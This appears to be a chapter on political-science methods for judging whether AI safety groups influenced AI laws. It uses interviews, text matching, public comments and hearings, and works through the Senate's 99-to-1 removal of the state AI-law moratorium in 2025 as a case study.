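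The numbers are partly arbitrary, as Fairfield and Charman admit. They discuss three explanations for why the United States hasn't used nuclear weapons since 1945: deterrence, a lack of military usefulness, and a taboo. Another scholar said all three looked equally plausible at first glance, but gave the taboo a starting probability of 40% rather than a third. Writing the numbers down still helps, because two people who disagree about the movement's influence can find out whether they disagree about the copied amendment or disagreed before they saw it.

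### Asking the people involved

Dür describes a more structured way to combine interviews with documents, developed by the political scientists Bas Arts and Piet Verschuren and called the EAR instrument, after ego, alter and researcher. A researcher studying the audit clause in Illinois's SB 315 would first ask Secure AI how much it had influenced the clause. She would then ask the other players, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, TechNet and the sponsors' staff, how much they thought Secure AI had influenced it. Finally, she would check both sets of answers against drafts and emails.

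All of these people have reasons to mislead her:

| Who is speaking | Why they might inflate the movement's influence | Why they might play it down |
|---|---|---|
| Safety groups | Donors want results | Looking powerful attracts opponents |
| A developer that backed the bill | It can deny that it wrote its own rules | It wants the credit with its staff and customers |
| Opponents | A powerful enemy helps them raise money and excuses their defeat | They don't want legislators to fear the movement |
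| Legislators | They can blame somebody else for an unpopular clause | They want to look independent |

The most useful answers go against the speaker's interests. If Secure AI told its biggest donor that the audits would have passed without the group's help, the researcher should take that seriously. She should give less weight to Secure AI and its opponents both calling the group powerful, because both may benefit from saying so.

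Interviewees can also be wrong without being dishonest. Dür notes that they reinterpret past events using what they have learned since, and connect events that had little to do with each other into a single story. Researchers make this worse by interviewing whoever is easiest to reach, which in Brussels usually means European Commission officials. In AI policy it may well mean non-profit staff, who are probably more willing to talk than company lawyers.

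Even researchers who agree on the facts may disagree about what "influential" means. Dür describes a study of an oil industry group that prevented the creation of a European compensation fund for oil spill victims. The study concluded that the group wasn't particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Dür objects that a group that gets what it wants should count as highly influential. The 72-hour reporting deadline that the RAISE Act's sponsors saved in New York could also be dismissed as a technicality.

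Dür doesn't offer a rule for reconciling the three parts of the EAR instrument when they disagree. Averaging them would be a mistake, since the average of exaggerated answers is still exaggerated. It makes more sense to look for the explanation that best accounts for all the answers, including the false ones.

### Borrowed words

People interviewed about a law may misremember events or say what pleases their donors, so the bill's text can look like better evidence. A researcher can use software to find strings of words that a law shares with an advocate's draft. Long or unusual strings are the best evidence of copying, particularly if the law repeats a mistake from the draft.

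But matching words may have been copied from another law. Governor Hochul's version of the RAISE Act closely followed California's SB 53, so if a Californian non-profit had drafted a sentence of SB 53, the same sentence could have appeared in her version even if no campaigner had spoken to her. The match would show who first wrote the sentence, but it wouldn't show who wanted it in New York's law.

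Text matching also misses influence that doesn't involve copying. Anthropic asked for a 15-day reporting deadline in California and SB 53 included one, but a single number is a weak textual match. If someone persuades legislators to delete a clause, the final law contains no words to match.

Public comments, which federal agencies generally have to invite before they issue a rule, are another source of text. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten agencies. They removed comments shorter than two pages, mass mailings and other unsuitable files, leaving 2,664 of 13,698 comments. They then used language models to extract the sources each comment cited and to help sort them into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites.

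Businesses' comments contained less technical evidence than most. They should contain a lot if businesses capture AI regulators by overwhelming them with such evidence, as some researchers fear. In comments of the same length, civil society organisations cited about 2.3 times as many sources as businesses, and universities cited 2.4 times as many. Universities also cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Of all the citations that commenters made to their own work, 55% came from 38 organisations, including 13 civil society organisations and ten businesses.

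This is a failed hoop test for one version of capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with evidence through public comments. Companies may still influence rules through private meetings or regulators' fear of lawsuits. The results don't show that the AI safety movement had influence either. The civil society category is much broader than the movement, and Tran and colleagues did not measure whether any comment changed a rule, partly because many of the proposals hadn't led to a rule.

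A study by Alexander Love, described by Tran and colleagues, suggests that checking which comments the agencies mention in their final rules would be a misleading way to fill that gap. Love examined 854 federal rules and found that about two thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often discuss comments they reject so that they can defend the rule in court. An agency that cites an AI safety group's comment might therefore be explaining why it rejected the comment.

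Hearings leave a record of what legislators said as well as what witnesses told them. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studied about 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. It grouped the statements by theme and identified three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must build it to protect American values.

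Some of her examples are suggestive. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the first hearing that AI might one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but that current systems couldn't do it. At the second hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out the caveat. Altman spoke first and the two examples match, so he may have influenced Blumenthal. But many people were saying the same things about AI in 2023, so Blumenthal could have heard them from someone else.

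Another of Leach's examples fails a hoop test. She quotes an Nvidia executive who said that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and notes that Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third, so the senator can't have got it from that testimony, and most likely both were using a cliché.

Leach's study also illustrates the risk of confusing access with influence. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, testified at the second hearing, but Blumenthal, who chaired it, said there that he didn't think a pause would happen. Leach's table lists Bengio under both academia and the technology industry, although many people would place him in the safety movement. A researcher who counted witnesses by category could therefore record the movement's access as the industry's.

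### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to President Trump's budget bill. The Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. At least six groups had opposed the moratorium and could claim some credit:

- state officials in both parties, who would have lost the power to regulate AI;
- child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media;
- musicians, who wanted to keep laws like Tennessee's 2024 ban on using AI to imitate a person's voice without permission;
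- populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon, who distrust large technology companies;
- AI safety groups, including Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation;
- Anthropic.

Putting the main events in order is a sensible place to start:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 16 | Forty state attorneys general write to Congress against the moratorium |
| May 22 | The House passes the budget bill, including the moratorium, by one vote |
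| June 3 | About 260 state legislators write against it. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene says she voted for the bill without knowing the moratorium was in it |
| June 5 | Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposes it in the New York Times. Senator Ted Cruz's committee publishes a version that uses federal broadband money to put pressure on states |
| June 27 | Seventeen Republican governors ask congressional leaders to remove it |
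| June 29 | Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agree on a five-year version with exemptions |
| June 30 | Blackburn abandons the deal |
| July 1 | The Senate votes to remove the moratorium |

Removing the moratorium took less opposition than the margin suggests. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat and independent voted to remove it, four Republicans were enough. Josh Hawley was already against it, and after Blackburn left the deal, other Republicans had little reason to defend a provision that was going to lose. Even Cruz voted to remove it. The moratorium was also a small part of a huge tax and spending bill, so the party's leaders could easily give it up. We therefore need to explain the votes of only a handful of Republicans, rather than those of all 99 senators who voted to remove it.

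Timing doesn't rule out any of the six groups, because all of them had acted before June 30. But it counts against the idea that public opinion was enough by itself. The House kept the moratorium on May 22 and the Senate removed it on July 1, and voters' views of AI can't have changed much in between. Greene's statement suggests the difference was that more Republicans had noticed the provision. Any of the six groups could have helped draw their attention to it.

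The terms that Cruz offered Blackburn are better evidence of why she was holding out than any press release, because a negotiator makes concessions on what he thinks the other person cares about. Cruz offered to exempt laws on children's online safety and on people's voices and likenesses, but not laws on catastrophic risk. Suppose we initially thought it equally likely that Blackburn was holding out over children and artists, over states' rights in general, or over catastrophic risk. If these exemptions had probabilities of 0.6, 0.15 and 0.05 under the three explanations, we should now give the explanations probabilities of 75%, 19% and 6%. Blackburn's own account also fits the first explanation. She said the compromise could let technology companies keep exploiting children, creators and conservatives, although a senator would probably give popular reasons whatever her real ones were.

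| Explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Public opinion was enough by itself | Unlikely, since opinion was much the same when the House passed the moratorium |
| The movement's warnings about catastrophe won the decisive Republican votes | Unlikely, given what Cruz offered Blackburn |
| Anthropic was decisive by itself | Unlikely, since the deal did nothing to meet the company's main concerns |
| State officials, conservatives, child-safety groups and musicians would have won without the movement or Anthropic | Survives |
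| The coalition needed the movement to organise it | Survives, but the public record hardly tests it |

The last two explanations differ on what would have happened without the movement, and the sequence of events fits both. The compromise exempted state laws only if they didn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and critics said this would make the exemptions useless. If a safety group spotted the problem and alerted the child-safety groups, who then called Blackburn, the movement could have been essential even though her statement doesn't mention it. Messages from June 29 and 30 would be the best place to check whether this happened.

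The groups may also have helped each other without coordinating. Beyeler points out in *Issue Campaigns, Coalitions, Movements* that moderate groups sometimes get access to decision-makers because more radical groups are protesting. Bannon's attacks may have made Republican senators more willing to listen to their governors, or the governors may have made it respectable to agree with Bannon.

After the vote, supporters of preemption tried and failed to add it to the annual defence bill in late 2025. On December 11 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an order can't repeal those laws. The White House helped to stop a Utah bill in February 2026, yet Illinois passed SB 315 that spring. Trade groups have kept asking Congress for a single national rulebook. After the Democrats' victories in November 2026, any such rulebook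 will need support from both parties to become law in the next Congress.
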